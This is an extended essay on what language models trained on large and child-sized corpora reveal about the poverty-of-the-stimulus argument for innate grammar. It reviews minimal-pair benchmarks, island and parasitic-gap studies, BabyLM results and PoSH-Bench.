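Under Bayes' theorem, the final odds are the same whether evidence reached a species through natural selection or an individual through its ears, because the posterior odds from one stage become the prior odds for the next. But the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument is only about the second stage, since it concerns what a child must already have when it starts listening. The evolutionary reading of a model's training on trillions of words therefore weakens both sides' favourite arguments. Empiricists can't use the model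 as proof that children need no innate grammar, and nativists can't object that it needed more data than a child, since evolution didn't work from one childhood's worth of experience either.

The evolutionary reading is much weaker for a network that starts from random settings and sees only as many words as a child does. Nothing in its training corresponds to a long evolutionary history, except whatever its designers selected for. Researchers can also vary the design to see which priors help.

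## Grammar tests of models trained on very large corpora

Most of the evidence about grammar in large language models comes from minimal pairs. Warstadt and colleagues generated about 67,000 of them from templates in 2020 for BLiMP, a widely used English collection. One pair consists of *Most legislatures haven't disliked children* and the same sentence with *hasn't*. Researchers score each sentence by multiplying together the probability the model gives each word based on the words before it. The model passes if the grammatical sentence scores higher.

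Asking a model which sentences are grammatical can underestimate how well it has learned the language. As Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, a model that had never seen the word *grammatical* would fail such a test however well it had learned the language. Answering in words also causes errors. According to *Explain-then-Process* (2025), models tend to start by paraphrasing the two sentences, which often removes the grammatical difference between them.

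### Probable sentences and grammatical ones

Chomsky pointed out in 1957 that a sentence can be grammatical without being probable. *Colorless green ideas sleep furiously* was extremely improbable when he made it up, yet English speakers recognise it as grammatical, and they reject *Furiously sleep ideas green colorless*. A mistake can also be probable, since people quite often continue *The keys to the cabinet* with *is* instead of *are*.

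Hu and colleagues explain why pairs get round this problem. In their analysis, the probability of a sentence depends on how likely anyone is to express that message, and on how likely they are to make an error while doing so. Let P(m) be the probability of the message, ε the chance of an error, and *K* the number of different errors a speaker could make. Then, approximately:

- P(correct sentence) = P(m) × (1 − ε)
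- P(sentence with one particular error) = P(m) × ε × (1 − ε) / *K*

Dividing the first line by the second gives *K*/ε because the message term cancels. If speakers made an error in one sentence out of 100 and there were 100 possible errors, the correct version would be 10,000 times as probable as the faulty one, whether the sentence was about shopping or green ideas.

When two sentences mean different things, comparing their probabilities doesn't isolate grammar, because the probabilities also depend on how likely each message is. A model may well give the ungrammatical *He went to the store herself* a higher probability than *Cordelia went to the store herself*, because people write *he* much more often than *Cordelia*. GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, gives *The moon emerge* a higher probability than the grammatical *The moons emerge*.

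Hu and colleagues checked the analysis on 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese. GPT-2 and Meta's much larger Llama-3-70B gave the grammatical sentence the higher probability in about 80% of the English pairs. The researchers then pooled all the English sentences and tried to separate grammatical from ungrammatical ones by probability alone. Even after they corrected for length and word frequency, a random grammatical sentence outscored a random ungrammatical one at most 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

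The linguist Evelina Leivada and colleagues count this overlap against the models, since people can judge a single sentence without comparing it to another. Hu and colleagues reply that even a model with perfect grammar would show the same overlap, because messages differ so much in probability. I think this reply successfully defends the method, though it also limits what a pass means. A model that passes reacts to the error, but minimal pairs can't show whether it also sorts sentences into grammatical and ungrammatical.

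A badly designed pair can also let a model pass for the wrong reason. Kodner and colleagues examined the BLiMP sentences that test subject-verb agreement. In two thirds of them, the subject is right next to the verb. In the rest, another noun comes between them, as in *A niece of most senators hasn't descended most slopes*, but the verb always agrees with the leftmost noun. A model that followed the rule "agree with the first noun" would get every pair right without representing phrases. The first-auxiliary rule for questions is a similar shortcut.

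### How current models score

Current models do well even when researchers just ask them to judge sentences. Tang and Qu (2026), in *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models*, gave three models 348 BLiMP pairs, each already judged by about twenty people, and 1,693 pairs in Quebec French. The models either chose the better sentence in each pair or rated every sentence separately from 1 to 5. The table shows how often each judge agreed with the majority of the other human judges.

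| Judge | English, choosing | English, rating | Quebec French, choosing | Quebec French, rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.3% | 90.1% | 91.4% | 77.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 94.0% | 82.7% | 90.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 93.7% | 81.2% | 90.4% | 73.5% |
| One person | 86.9% | – | 86.2% | – |
| Majority of five people | 93.4% | – | 92.9% | – |

In English, all three models match a panel of five people when choosing between paired sentences. They do worse when rating sentences one at a time, but part of the drop may come from ties, since two sentences can get the same rating on a five-point scale.

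The English scores are less impressive than they look. In 19 of the 348 pairs, at most half of the people chose the sentence that BLiMP labels as grammatical. They split evenly, for instance, between *James is pleasant to flee from* and *James is apt to flee from*. A program that always picked BLiMP's answer would therefore agree with the majority about 95% of the time, roughly as often as the models do. On these 19 pairs, individual people chose against the label 47% of the time, and the models only 9% to 20% of the time. BLiMP has been public since 2020, so the training data may have included it or the linguistics behind it. The models' answers may reflect what linguists say about English more than English speakers' own judgments.

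Tang and Qu also scored ten smaller open models by probability. Among pairs in both languages where people backed the official label, the small models' accuracy was 18.9 points lower on those that Gemini's ratings got wrong than on those they got right. For pairs that one human judge got wrong, the drop was only 13.7 points. So models from different companies tend to fail on the same sentences, and people often find those sentences easy.

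### Fillers, gaps and islands

An overall score mixes easy rules with hard ones, so it says little about the constructions that nativists care about. Islands are a better case, and the best-known attempt to use large models against the nativist argument concerns them. In a question or clause with *who* or *what*, linguists call the question word the filler, and the empty place where it would otherwise stand the gap. A filler needs a gap, and a gap needs a filler:

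| | Gap after *with* | No gap |
|---|---|---|
| **With a filler** | I know who you talked with yesterday. (grammatical) | I know who you talked with Mary yesterday. (ungrammatical) |
| **Without a filler** | I know that you talked with yesterday. (ungrammatical) | I know that you talked with Mary yesterday. (grammatical) |

Wilcox, Futrell and Levy (2022), in *Using Computational Models to Test Syntactic Learnability*, borrowed this four-way design from experiments on human readers. They measured surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability, so unexpected words have high surprisal. If a model has learned the dependency, *who* should lower the surprisal of a gap and raise the surprisal of a noun that fills it. Comparing all four sentences also removes effects unrelated to the filler, such as *yesterday* being a common word.

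The four models tested were GPT-2, GPT-3 and two LSTMs, an older kind of network that processes text one word at a time. One of the LSTMs was trained on about 90 million words of Wikipedia, or roughly eight years of a child's input at 11 million words a year. GPT-2's training data was equivalent to 730 years of input, and GPT-3's to 10,300 years.

According to Wilcox and colleagues, the models learned the basic link between filler and gap, and also that a filler can be any distance from its gap and that the gap has to be in the right structural position. Inside an island, a gap is wrong even after *who*, as in *I know who the question whether jumped surprised Mary yesterday*. There the filler had less effect on the models' expectations, as it should. Wilcox and colleagues concluded that their results count against the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument for this structure. *Large Language Models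 and the Argument From the Poverty of the Stimulus* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2023) summarises Wilcox and colleagues' view as being that whatever biases people bring to language learning might then not be specific to language. Wilcox and colleagues accepted that some of their models had read far more than a child hears, which weakens the conclusion.

### One filler, two gaps

*Large Language Models and the Argument from the Poverty of the Stimulus* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024), the published version of the reply, examines cases where the ban on gaps inside islands doesn't hold. *I know who John's talking to is going to annoy you soon* is ungrammatical because *who* belongs after *talking to*, inside the subject, and subjects are islands. The sentence becomes acceptable without *you*. *I know who John's talking to is going to annoy soon* means that John's talking to a certain person is going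 to annoy that person. Linguists call the gap inside the subject a parasitic gap because it is possible only when there is another gap, here the one after *annoy*.

Something similar happens with *and*, in a pattern called across-the-board movement. *I know who John met recently and is going to annoy you soon* is bad, while *I know who John met recently and is going to annoy soon* is fine because both halves have a gap.

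Lan and colleagues generated 8,064 sets of sentences for parasitic gaps and 6,624 for across-the-board movement, and tested seven models on them. The models' training text ranged from 8.6 million words of conversation with children to 402 billion words for GPT-j, an open model. The test was lenient, since a model passed if it gave the grammatical continuation (*soon*) any higher probability than the ungrammatical one (*you*).

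GPT-3 did best, giving the higher probability to the correct sentence in 40.9% of parasitic gap cases and 71.6% of across-the-board movement cases. The other models did so in at most 18.1% and 30.1% of cases, respectively.

The models may have assigned *you* a high probability just because it is a common word. To allow for this, the researchers used the four-way design again and tested only whether a gap became relatively more likely after *who* than after *that*. Scores rose for every model except one, but only GPT-3 and GPT-j scored convincingly high. GPT-2 stayed below 80% after training on 730 years' worth of text, and the Wikipedia models did much worse.

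These failures might have occurred because the text contained too little evidence, or because the networks were too weak to learn the pattern from any text. To find out which, Lan and colleagues added 200 sentences with the two constructions to the Wikipedia corpus and retrained one network from scratch. The added sentences, such as *I know who John's praising of amused lately*, were simpler than the test sentences, so the network could not pass by memorising them.

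| Test | Original corpus | With 200 extra sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Parasitic gaps, grammatical version more probable | 1.3% | 5.3% |
| Parasitic gaps, gap more expected after *who* | 14.4% | 65.5% |
| Across-the-board, grammatical version more probable | 13.7% | 35.8% |
| Across-the-board, gap more expected after *who* | 56.7% | 97.2% |

Because richer input helped the network, Lan and colleagues infer that the original input was too poor, and that people who know these constructions must get part of that knowledge from an innate bias. They call the conclusion tentative. They trained the network only once on the richer corpus, and the original corpus might contain indirect evidence that a better learner could have used.

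The score would be near 50% if *who* made no difference to the network's predictions. At 14.4%, it shows that *who* made the second gap *less* expected. The network had probably learned that each filler has one gap, and counted the gap after *talking to* as that one. This rule is simple and fits nearly every English sentence, but it is wrong in this case. Nativists expect such mistakes from a learner without innate grammar.

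The small size of the repair counts against the nativist argument. Wikipedia sentences in this corpus average 27 words, so adding 200 to 90 million words amounts to about one sentence in 16,500. That addition raised one score from 57% to 97%. The general learner evidently needed very little direct evidence, although the task was easier because the added sentences came from templates much like those of the test. The nativist case therefore depends on children hearing almost no sentences of this type before they know the construction. If people master parasitic gaps only after years of reading, a fair comparison would use a much larger corpus than a small child's.

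The largest models' better results also show that the pattern can be learned from enough text. Current models learn from about a hundred times more text than GPT-3 did, so they would probably pass, but that would not be evidence about how children learn.

### Do language models refute Chomsky?

Piantadosi draws the boldest conclusion from the models' success. In a 2023 manuscript, he argued that they refute Chomsky's approach to language and undermine "virtually every strong claim for the innateness of language". He observed that modern models hardly ever make grammatical errors, although their design is "relatively unconstrained". He also argued that, if we judge a theory by how well it predicts, a language model is a better theory of language than anything from generative linguistics, Chomsky's tradition of describing a language by explicit rules. Since the models treat syntax and meaning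 together, he saw no need for a separate, partly innate system of syntax. To the objection that children need far less data, he replied that methods for training on small corpora would inevitably improve.

Katzir, a linguist at Tel Aviv University who also worked on the parasitic-gap tests, does not object to studying models with the tools of cognitive science, but he finds it remarkable that anyone would consider them good theories of how people process language. One reason he gives is that the difference between a likely sentence and a grammatical one is "entirely foreign" to the models. Lan and colleagues give the example of *The keys to the cabinet is*, a mistake people make more often when they are in a hurry than when they have time. In their view, a network that gives *is* the higher probability is wrong because its knowledge is faulty, so it has no slip to correct. This is a good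 objection to treating a model's raw probabilities as a theory of grammar. It has less force against recent models that can write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives them something like a second look.

Kodner and colleagues object to inferring mechanism from behaviour. A digital clock and an analog clock can keep the same time, and a network that produces the same sentences as a person may likewise do it in a completely different way. There are signs that it does. Children learning English often say *feeled* for *felt*, applying the regular ending where it doesn't belong, but they very rarely make the opposite mistake, such as *wang* for *winged*. Studies of both 1980s and more recent networks keep finding a different pattern of errors, even where overall accuracy is high. GPT-3 also had perfect access to its last 2,000 words or so, which no human listener has.

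They add that prediction isn't explanation. Ptolemy's astronomy predicted the planets' movements fairly well but was wrong. They also deny that the networks are unconstrained, since nobody knows what biases the networks' designs contain.

I think Kodner and colleagues have a stronger argument that language models are not theories of human language than Piantadosi has that they are. But Piantadosi's case against innate grammar doesn't require them to be theories. It would be enough for a single learner to acquire grammar without innate grammar, however it works inside, as long as it had no unfair advantage in data or built-in biases. His prediction about small corpora therefore matters more than his claim about theories, and the yearly BabyLM competition now tests that prediction.

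### What a success can prove

Warstadt and Bowman (2022), in *What Artificial Neural Networks Can Tell Us About Human Language Acquisition*, work out when a model's success carries over to children. Their method is to remove evidence from the training data. Suppose someone claims that learners must hear sentences with several nested clauses, such as *I think you know that John told the lawyer where the girl lives*, before they can tell that *live* would be wrong there. Researchers can delete every such sentence from the corpus, train a model on the rest, and test whether it still gets the verb right. If it does, the claim is false for that model.

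It is also false for children, provided that the model has no relevant advantage over them. A learner that succeeds with less help shows that one with more help can succeed too. Warstadt and Bowman list the advantages on each side:

| | People | Typical language models |
|---|---|---|
| **From the surroundings** | Sight, touch and movement; conversation; acting on the world; tone and rhythm of speech | Amount of text; carefully edited writing; punctuation |
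| **Built in** | Number of parameters; general biases; perhaps biases specific to language | Numerical precision; size of working memory |

Taking the extra text away from a model is much easier than giving it a body and a family, which is why Warstadt and Bowman think that successes are more informative than failures. A text-only model that fails may have failed because it lacks the things in the left-hand column.

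Kodner and colleagues hold the opposite view. They argue that a success counts only if the test could have exposed a shortcut, which many tests can't, while a failure at least proves that this particular model, with this training, is not a good model of a person. Both sides can be right because they are asking different questions. Failures are more informative about how people learn grammar, but showing that a rule can be learned from a given text requires a success on a test that rules out shortcuts. Lan and colleagues' first result was an ambiguous failure, and they used their second experiment to try to remove some of the ambiguity.

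Warstadt and Bowman themselves point out another limit of a model's success, which is that a rule can be learnable and still be innate. An animal born with useful knowledge has a head start over one that must learn it, so evolution might have built in a rule that children could have learned anyway.

How much a large model's success proves also depends on which nativist claim it is used to test. In *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2024) distinguish two claims that people often conflate. The stronger claim is that no amount of language would be enough for a learner without innate grammar. It has lost popularity among linguists but still appears in a 2021 textbook. The developmental claim is that the language children actually hear is not enough for such a learner. Large models seriously challenge the stronger claim because they have learned so much syntax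 from text alone. They do not refute the developmental claim, because they are trained on far more language than children hear and learn in very different circumstances.

In *Connectionism and Three Levels of Nativism* (1990), the philosophers William Ramsey and Stephen Stich identified three conclusions of increasing strength in Chomsky's argument. Neural networks could then handle only fragments of language, but Ramsey and Stich asked what would happen to each conclusion if a network learned to judge sentences as children do.

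| Conclusion | What it says | What a successful network would do to it |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal nativism | Children have an innate learning mechanism with a strong bias towards some grammars | Nothing, because the network must have such a bias too |
| Anti-empiricism | The bias goes beyond simplicity and the other general principles that a good scientist uses | Undermine Chomsky's argument for it, but leave the question open |
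| Rationalism | The bias serves only language | Threaten it, unless the network needed a design or preparation special to language |

Minimal nativism is safe because a network, like any other learner, needs a prior to go beyond its data.

The argument for anti-empiricism uses an imaginary scientist who is given the sentences a child hears and may use any scientific method to find the grammar, but may not learn the language herself. Chomsky held that she would fail because she would think of the right grammar but also of others that were just as simple and fitted the sentences just as well. The child, who picks the right one, must then have a bias that the scientist lacks. The same argument about networks would require two equally simple networks that give the same judgments on everything a child is likely to hear and different judgments elsewhere. Ramsey and Stich had no such examples, but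 saw no reason why there couldn't be any.

Rationalism is the claim that Chomsky's critics most want to refute, and the only one that Ramsey and Stich thought a network could show to be false. They said this would take a learner that masters much of a child's grammar without any design specific to language, and that can also master quite different tasks. The transformer comes close, since engineers developed it for text but the same architecture now handles images as well. If a transformer learned the hard cases from as much language as a child receives, it would seriously threaten rationalism. Large models can't provide this evidence, however well they score, because they train on far more language than that.

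### Matching sentences and matching knowledge

Dupre raises a more basic objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Linguists distinguish competence, what speakers know about their language, from performance, what they say and write. The poverty-of-the-stimulus argument is about competence. A network that matches people's sentences, or even their judgements, has matched their performance. Dupre argues that such a network doesn't show that the rules people use can be learned from the data unless it has learned those rules itself.

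A network trained on text may not have learned the grammar behind it. Text depends on grammar, but also on the writer's beliefs, intentions, memory and wish to be understood. The network learns to capture all of this as compactly as it can, and the most compact summary need not contain the grammar as a separate part. Linguists also choose between grammars using evidence that plays no part in the network's training, such as comparisons with other languages and the way children develop.

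Probing studies test whether a network's internal activity contains grammatical information. Researchers record the activity while the network processes sentences, then train a second, usually smaller model to predict a grammatical property from it, such as whether the subject is singular or plural. If the second model succeeds, the information is there, but the network may not use it, just as engine noise can indicate a car's speed without driving the wheels. Intervention studies test whether the network uses the information. Researchers change the pattern the probe found, for example from singular to plural, and check whether the network now predicts a different verb form. If it does, the pattern helps produce the behaviour.

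Successful interventions considerably weaken Dupre's objection, because they show that a network can represent a grammatical property and use it, not just imitate sentences that have it. But number is a simple property, and a network could represent it while still following the crude rule about the leftmost noun. To match what a speaker knows about questions or islands, a network would have to represent which words form a phrase and which clause is the main one, and use that information to choose the auxiliary or rule out the gap.

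Another reply is that linguists also have to infer people's competence, largely from judgements about sentences. If a network gave the same judgements as people on every construction, including rare and artificial ones, either it would have learned something equivalent to the human rules, or the judgements would no longer be good evidence that people follow those rules. Both outcomes would weaken the nativist argument. Dupre could still appeal to his other kinds of evidence, but much of the traditional case rests on judgements.

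So the strength of his objection depends on how closely models match people. Linzen and Baroni (2021) judged that networks had learned a surprising amount of syntax but still fell short of human competence. Scores have risen since, but current models' judgments still rarely differ from a doubtful label where people's do, and different models make errors on the same sentences that people find easy. Warstadt and Bowman think such models are useful even without a perfect match, because researchers can compare a network's knowledge of one construction with a person's and test whether that knowledge can be learned.

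## Grammar in models trained on child-sized corpora

To test whether a child's input is enough to learn grammar, researchers train networks on about as much language as a child gets. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition to train such networks, began in 2023.

### The BabyLM Challenge

The organisers of the BabyLM Challenge started from an estimate that children hear 2 to 7 million words a year, or 24 to 84 million by the age of twelve. They rounded this up to 100 million for the larger track. The smaller track allows 10 million words, roughly what a child hears in the first two to five years. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) describes the first year's corpus, about 56% of which was transcribed or scripted speech. Film and television subtitles made up the largest part, at 31 million words. Speech addressed to young children came to only about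 4 million, because fewer than 10 million words of such transcripts were available.

Thirty-one teams entered 162 models that year. Many presented the text in a child-like order, from simple to complex, but this seldom helped. The winners changed the network or its training task instead. Most of the best entries have been masked language models, which learn by guessing hidden words from the words on both sides. GPT-BERT, which Lucas Charpentier and David Samuel entered in 2024, learns by both guessing hidden words and predicting the next word. It has the best scores on BLiMP, the collection of English minimal pairs, with 81.2% after 10 million words and 86.1% after 100 million, according to *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024).

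| Model | 10 million words | 100 million words |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the organisers' own models, 2023 | 63% | 75% |
| ELC-BERT, winner in 2023 | 80% | 85% |
| GPT-BERT, winner in 2024 | 81.2% | 86.1% |
| GPT-BERT, retrained in 2025 with at most ten passes over the text | 71.7% | 79.3% |
| Best recursive transformer, 2026, at most ten passes | 72.2% | 80.7% |

In the first year's tests, the winning model scored slightly higher than Meta's Llama 2, which scored 84%. The winner had trained on a child-sized corpus of 100 million words, and Llama 2 on 2 trillion, 20,000 times as many.

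People still do better than the BabyLM models. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs*, put the human baseline at close to 90% for individuals and 96% for the pooled judgement of twenty people. They treat 90% as the score a model should reach before its grammar is called human-like, and no BabyLM entry has reached it. They compare the models with adults, but argue that this is fair because several studies find that children have adult-like syntax by the age of five, after exposure to about 50 million words.

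The 81% and 86% are averages over 67 kinds of sentence pair, many of which test ordinary rules such as subject-verb agreement. Nativists do not claim that children lack evidence for these ordinary rules.

### Reading the same text many times

The word limit applies to the size of the corpus, not to how many times a network is trained on it. In the first two years, entrants could repeat the text as often as they liked, and the organisers argued that people also replay experiences in memory. After noticing that the models trained on the most repetitions did best, the organisers capped total exposure for 2025 at ten times the corpus. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, justify the cap on the grounds that dozens or hundreds of repetitions are implausible for a child and that unlimited repetition favours teams with more computing power.

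The table shows a drop of about 9 points at 10 million words and 7 at 100 million between the two versions of GPT-BERT. Rereading is probably not the whole cause. Bazin and colleagues note that the 2024 version was trained on equal parts of the BabyLM corpus, educational web pages and Cosmopedia, a collection of textbook-style passages, so only about 10% of its text was speech to children. The organisers also rewrote their testing software for 2025. The capped scores are still the fairer comparison with a child, although ten passes over 100 million words amount to a billion words of exposure. They are about 10 points below an individual adult's score at 100 million words and nearly 20 below at 10 million.

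Gülbahar, Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers*, found that ordinary next-word predictors got worse when they trained for longer on the same text, and that larger networks eventually started to memorise small corpora. Their own design runs the text through one shared layer up to 24 times instead of using many different layers. This gives the network more computation per word without many more adjustable numbers, and the design produced the best capped scores in the table.

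Results from the 2026 round are similar. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that the highest English BLiMP score on the public leaderboard on 6 May was 80.75%, at about 100 million words. It also reports that a model trained only on French, within the same word limit, scored 85.97% on pairs in Quebec French. For the smaller track, *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists ten leading models as of 8 September, with BLiMP scores between 67% and 73%. Qiushi Engine, an AI research system, designed the model with the highest overall score.

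That model's training included condensed restatements of the text. Edman and Fraser (2026), in *Qwenfant*, took first place at the time they submitted in the new multilingual track, which covers English, Dutch and Chinese, by having a large language model summarise and translate the training data. Such methods keep the word count small, but the condensed text may carry over some of what the large model learned from its own enormous corpus. Children do not learn from text prepared this way, so these entries are weaker evidence about children than their word counts suggest.

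### Question formation from speech to children

BabyLM's general scores provide little evidence about how models handle the yes/no questions central to the nativist argument. Aditya Yedetore and colleagues tested models on these questions in 2023. They trained a transformer and an LSTM on roughly 9 million words from CHILDES, the archive of conversations with children. Neither design has a built-in preference for phrase structure.

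The networks were then trained to turn statements into questions, using only statements for which the main-clause rule and the first-auxiliary rule give the same result. The rules differ on a statement such as *Mary who doesn't like her car does like her bike*, where the main-clause rule begins the question with *does* and the first-auxiliary rule begins it with *doesn't*. Since the training examples fit both rules, whichever rule the networks applied to such statements had to come from their own biases and what they had learned from the conversations.

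Bazin and colleagues report that the transformer gave the correct auxiliary the higher probability in 26% of cases and the LSTM in 15%, both below the 50% expected by chance. Both networks favoured the wrong rule, the one Chomsky expected a general learner to try first.

Yedetore and colleagues concluded that learning to generalise as people do from text alone takes stronger biases than these standard networks have. That conclusion holds for the two networks they trained. Later experiments surveyed by Yang and colleagues got better results from longer training, from text richer in complex sentences, and from teaching networks what the sentences mean. Most of these experiments used artificial sentences, so they do not show that real speech to children would be enough. The improvement from meaning is still suggestive, because a child who hears a question usually has some idea what the speaker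 wants to know.

### Removing the crucial sentences

PoSH-Bench, which Yang and colleagues built in 2026, covers four of the disputed phenomena: yes/no questions, islands, binding and *wanna*. It has 4,500 minimal pairs, 500 for each of nine sentence types, and uses only common words that occur in all the training texts. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored above 90% on every type, so the pairs are not too confusing to judge.

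They assembled training corpora of 10, 30 and 50 million words, about three quarters transcribed speech. They then deleted the direct evidence for the question and binding rules. They deleted nothing for islands and *wanna*, because the input contains no direct evidence for them. To check the filter, they read 1,000 of the remaining sentences that might have revealed the question rule and found none that did. In a similar check for binding, they found six sentences that revealed the rule, which suggests about 30 in a corpus of 1.5 million sentences.

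They trained each network three times from different random starting points. The table gives average scores for transformers of the same general design as GPT-2. For comparison, it also includes a program that only counts sequences of up to five words and the original GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on 40 gigabytes of text. Guessing would give 50%.

| Phenomenon | Transformer, 10 million | Transformer, 30 million | Transformer, 50 million | Five-word counter, 50 million | GPT-2 |
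|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Islands | 68.2% | 72.0% | 72.2% | 61.4% | 95.1% |
| Yes/no questions | 55.7% | 54.7% | 53.8% | 56.9% | 78.7% |
| Binding | 52.8% | 57.6% | 65.1% | 43.1% | 77.5% |
| *Wanna* | 77.7% | 70.1% | 84.9% | 74.6% | 43.6% |

Yang and colleagues stress that the transformers scored above chance on all four phenomena after only 10 million words, without direct evidence for any of them. They infer that transformers can learn facts about sentence structure from indirect evidence. The scores for binding and islands give this some support. They rise with more text and, by 50 million words, are well above those of the five-word counter, which cannot represent phrases.

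The inference is weak for questions. A score of 55.7% means about 835 correct choices out of 1,500, where guessing would give about 750. The difference is too large to be luck, but the transformer could have scored this well without learning the rule. The five-word counter did better than the transformer at every size, so counting word sequences is enough to produce scores like these. The transformer's score also fell as the corpus grew. At 100 million words, with the direct evidence left in, it was 51.9%, no longer distinguishable from guessing.

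The *wanna* scores are hard to interpret for another reason. Yang and colleagues compared sentences like *When do you wanna laugh?* and *Who do you wanna laugh?* They avoided the more natural comparison, between *want to* and *wanna* in the same question, because *want to* is so much more common that it would win on frequency. But a network could prefer the *when* sentence without having learned anything about contraction, because *when* fits better than *who* with a verb that takes no object. The five-word counter scored 74.6%, which suggests that familiar word sequences explain much of the networks' success. GPT-2 scored below chance, probably because it was trained mostly on written text, where *wanna* is rare.

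The averages also hide large differences between sentence types. In *What did Ruth who helped like the girl?*, the question word belongs inside a relative clause, which is an island. At all three sizes, the transformers preferred the grammatical *What did Ruth who helped the girl like?* in fewer than 45% of pairs. On islands that begin with *whether* or *who*, they scored over 80%. Binding scores also varied. With 50 million words, the transformers got 79.9% on pairs like *The boy said the girl likes herself*, where *herself* can only refer to the nearer person. They got 50.3% when the subject contained a second person of the other sex, as in *The boy said the girl's dad likes himself*, where a network has to identify *dad*, not *girl*, as the head of the phrase.

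GPT-2 scores much higher on everything except *wanna*. Its smallest version has the same architecture as the networks that Yang and colleagues trained on 30 and 50 million words, so that architecture can learn a good deal about islands, questions and binding given enough text. Child-sized corpora were too small for this learner, but these results don't show whether they would be too small for a better one.

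### Putting the sentences back

If direct evidence is what learners lack, then restoring it should help. Yang and colleagues put the deleted kinds of sentence back at their natural rates. They also trained networks on the same number of words from Wikipedia. These are the transformers' scores at 50 million words:

| Phenomenon | Direct evidence removed | Direct evidence restored | Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|---|
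| Islands | 72.2% | 76.2% | 75.7% |
| Yes/no questions | 53.8% | 54.1% | 58.7% |
| Binding | 65.1% | 62.1% | 61.7% |
| *Wanna* | 84.9% | 75.2% | 51.4% |

Restoring the evidence made almost no difference to questions and slightly lowered the score for binding. Scores changed more for islands and *wanna*, where the researchers had removed no direct evidence. They suggest that deleting so many questions made the remaining ones with *wanna* more prominent. Chance variation between training runs probably contributed too.

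This bears on Pullum and Scholz's dispute with Legate and Yang over how many crucial sentences a learner needs. At the natural rate of about 0.2%, the 50-million-word corpus contained about 13,000 sentences that the deliberately broad filter classed as direct evidence for the question rule. Even if only one in ten was genuine, the network saw more than a thousand, far more than an ideal learner would have needed, and learned nothing measurable from them.

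Lan and colleagues, by contrast, got a large gain from only 200 extra sentences, but those sentences resembled the test, whereas the questions in PoSH-Bench's corpus are a scattered, natural mixture. The number of crucial sentences therefore matters less than whether the learner can recognise what they have in common. That ability is part of the learner's prior, so the result supports the view that some strong bias is necessary, though it does not show that the bias must be specific to language.

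Yang and colleagues write that training on child-like text gave better results than training on Wikipedia for binding, questions and *wanna*. But in their own results for questions, the transformers did better with Wikipedia at all four corpus sizes, for example 60.4% against 51.9% at 100 million words. The advantage of child-like text is clearest for *wanna*, which occurs in only 0.011% of the Wikipedia sentences. Even there the results are unstable. With 100 million words of Wikipedia, the average score was 65.7%, with a standard deviation of 23 points across the three training runs.

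Earlier comparisons also found little advantage in training on speech to children. Bazin and colleagues cite one in which small GPT-2 networks scored 61% on BLiMP after training on 4.3 million words, whether from CHILDES or Wikipedia.

### Learning "a beautiful five days" without hearing it

Indirect evidence works better for some constructions than for the question rule. In 2024, Kanishka Misra and Kyle Mahowald studied phrases like *a beautiful five days*, which have an article, an adjective, a number and a plural noun in that order, even though *a* normally goes with a singular noun. The construction is rare, and a child might never hear some versions of it.

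Misra and Mahowald trained transformers on 100 million words after deleting every example of the construction in *a beautiful five days*. The networks still gave such phrases higher probabilities than scrambled variants. By changing the corpus further, the researchers traced this to related phrases such as *a few days*, which also put *a* before a plural noun. The networks had generalised from a common pattern to a rare one, and they did so more readily when the examples they saw were more varied.

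This is the clearest case of a network learning a rare form from indirect evidence on roughly as many words as a child hears, although children hear 100 million words by early adolescence, not by the age of four. It counters the claim that learners must hear a construction to know it. It does not extend to the harder claim about questions, because *a few days* is evidence for *a beautiful five days*, whereas simple questions such as *Is the boy ill?* fit both the right rule and the wrong one. A learner that generalises from those questions may learn either rule.

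### Adding a bias to the network

If these networks lack a useful bias, researchers can try to supply one. Yang and colleagues tried adding three biases, all in a small transformer trained for ten passes on 10 million words.

The first came from training the network for 2,000 steps on strings of brackets, in which every opening bracket has a matching closing one, before any training on English. Brackets can sit inside other brackets, as phrases sit inside phrases, so this might make the network more likely to pick up nested structure, though it teaches no English grammar.

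The second was much stronger. Parsing software first worked out the grammatical structure of every training sentence. The network learned to direct its attention according to how close words are in that structure as well as in the sentence. In this respect, it was like a child who already knows how words group into phrases. The parser had learned from sentences that people had annotated, so this knowledge came from outside the 10 million words.

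The third imitated a young child's short memory. The psychologist Elissa Newport proposed in 1990 that children may learn grammar well because they can take in only small pieces of language at a time. The researchers penalised attention to distant words and cut the penalty by 40% after each pass, so that by the tenth pass it was about 1% of its starting strength.

The network with syntax-guided attention did best on three general tests of grammar, including BLiMP, and the networks with the early memory limit came next. The differences were smaller and less consistent on PoSH-Bench. Syntax-guided attention helped with questions and binding but not islands. Bracket practice combined with the memory limit helped with islands.

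A bias that improves grammar in general therefore need not help much with the phenomena the nativist argument rests on. Yang and colleagues suggest that learners may need several biases working together, or that other ways of building in the same biases would do better. They trained these networks at only one corpus size, and the gains might differ at 50 million words. The limited help from syntax-guided attention is still a problem for a simple version of nativism, because giving a learner information about phrase structure was not enough to make it learn the island constraints. A nativist can answer that the innate knowledge includes the constraints themselves, or that the network received a poor copy of the innate knowledge.

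In 2025, Thomas McCoy and Thomas Griffiths started from a Bayesian model, whose prior is an explicit set of probabilities over possible patterns. They drew many small artificial languages from that prior and had a neural network practise learning them, one after another, from a few examples each. This changed the network's starting settings until it could learn new languages of that kind quickly, as the Bayesian model does. McCoy and Griffiths call this distilling the prior into the network. They then trained the network on English, and it outperformed an ordinary network on recursion, the nesting of a phrase inside another of the same kind.

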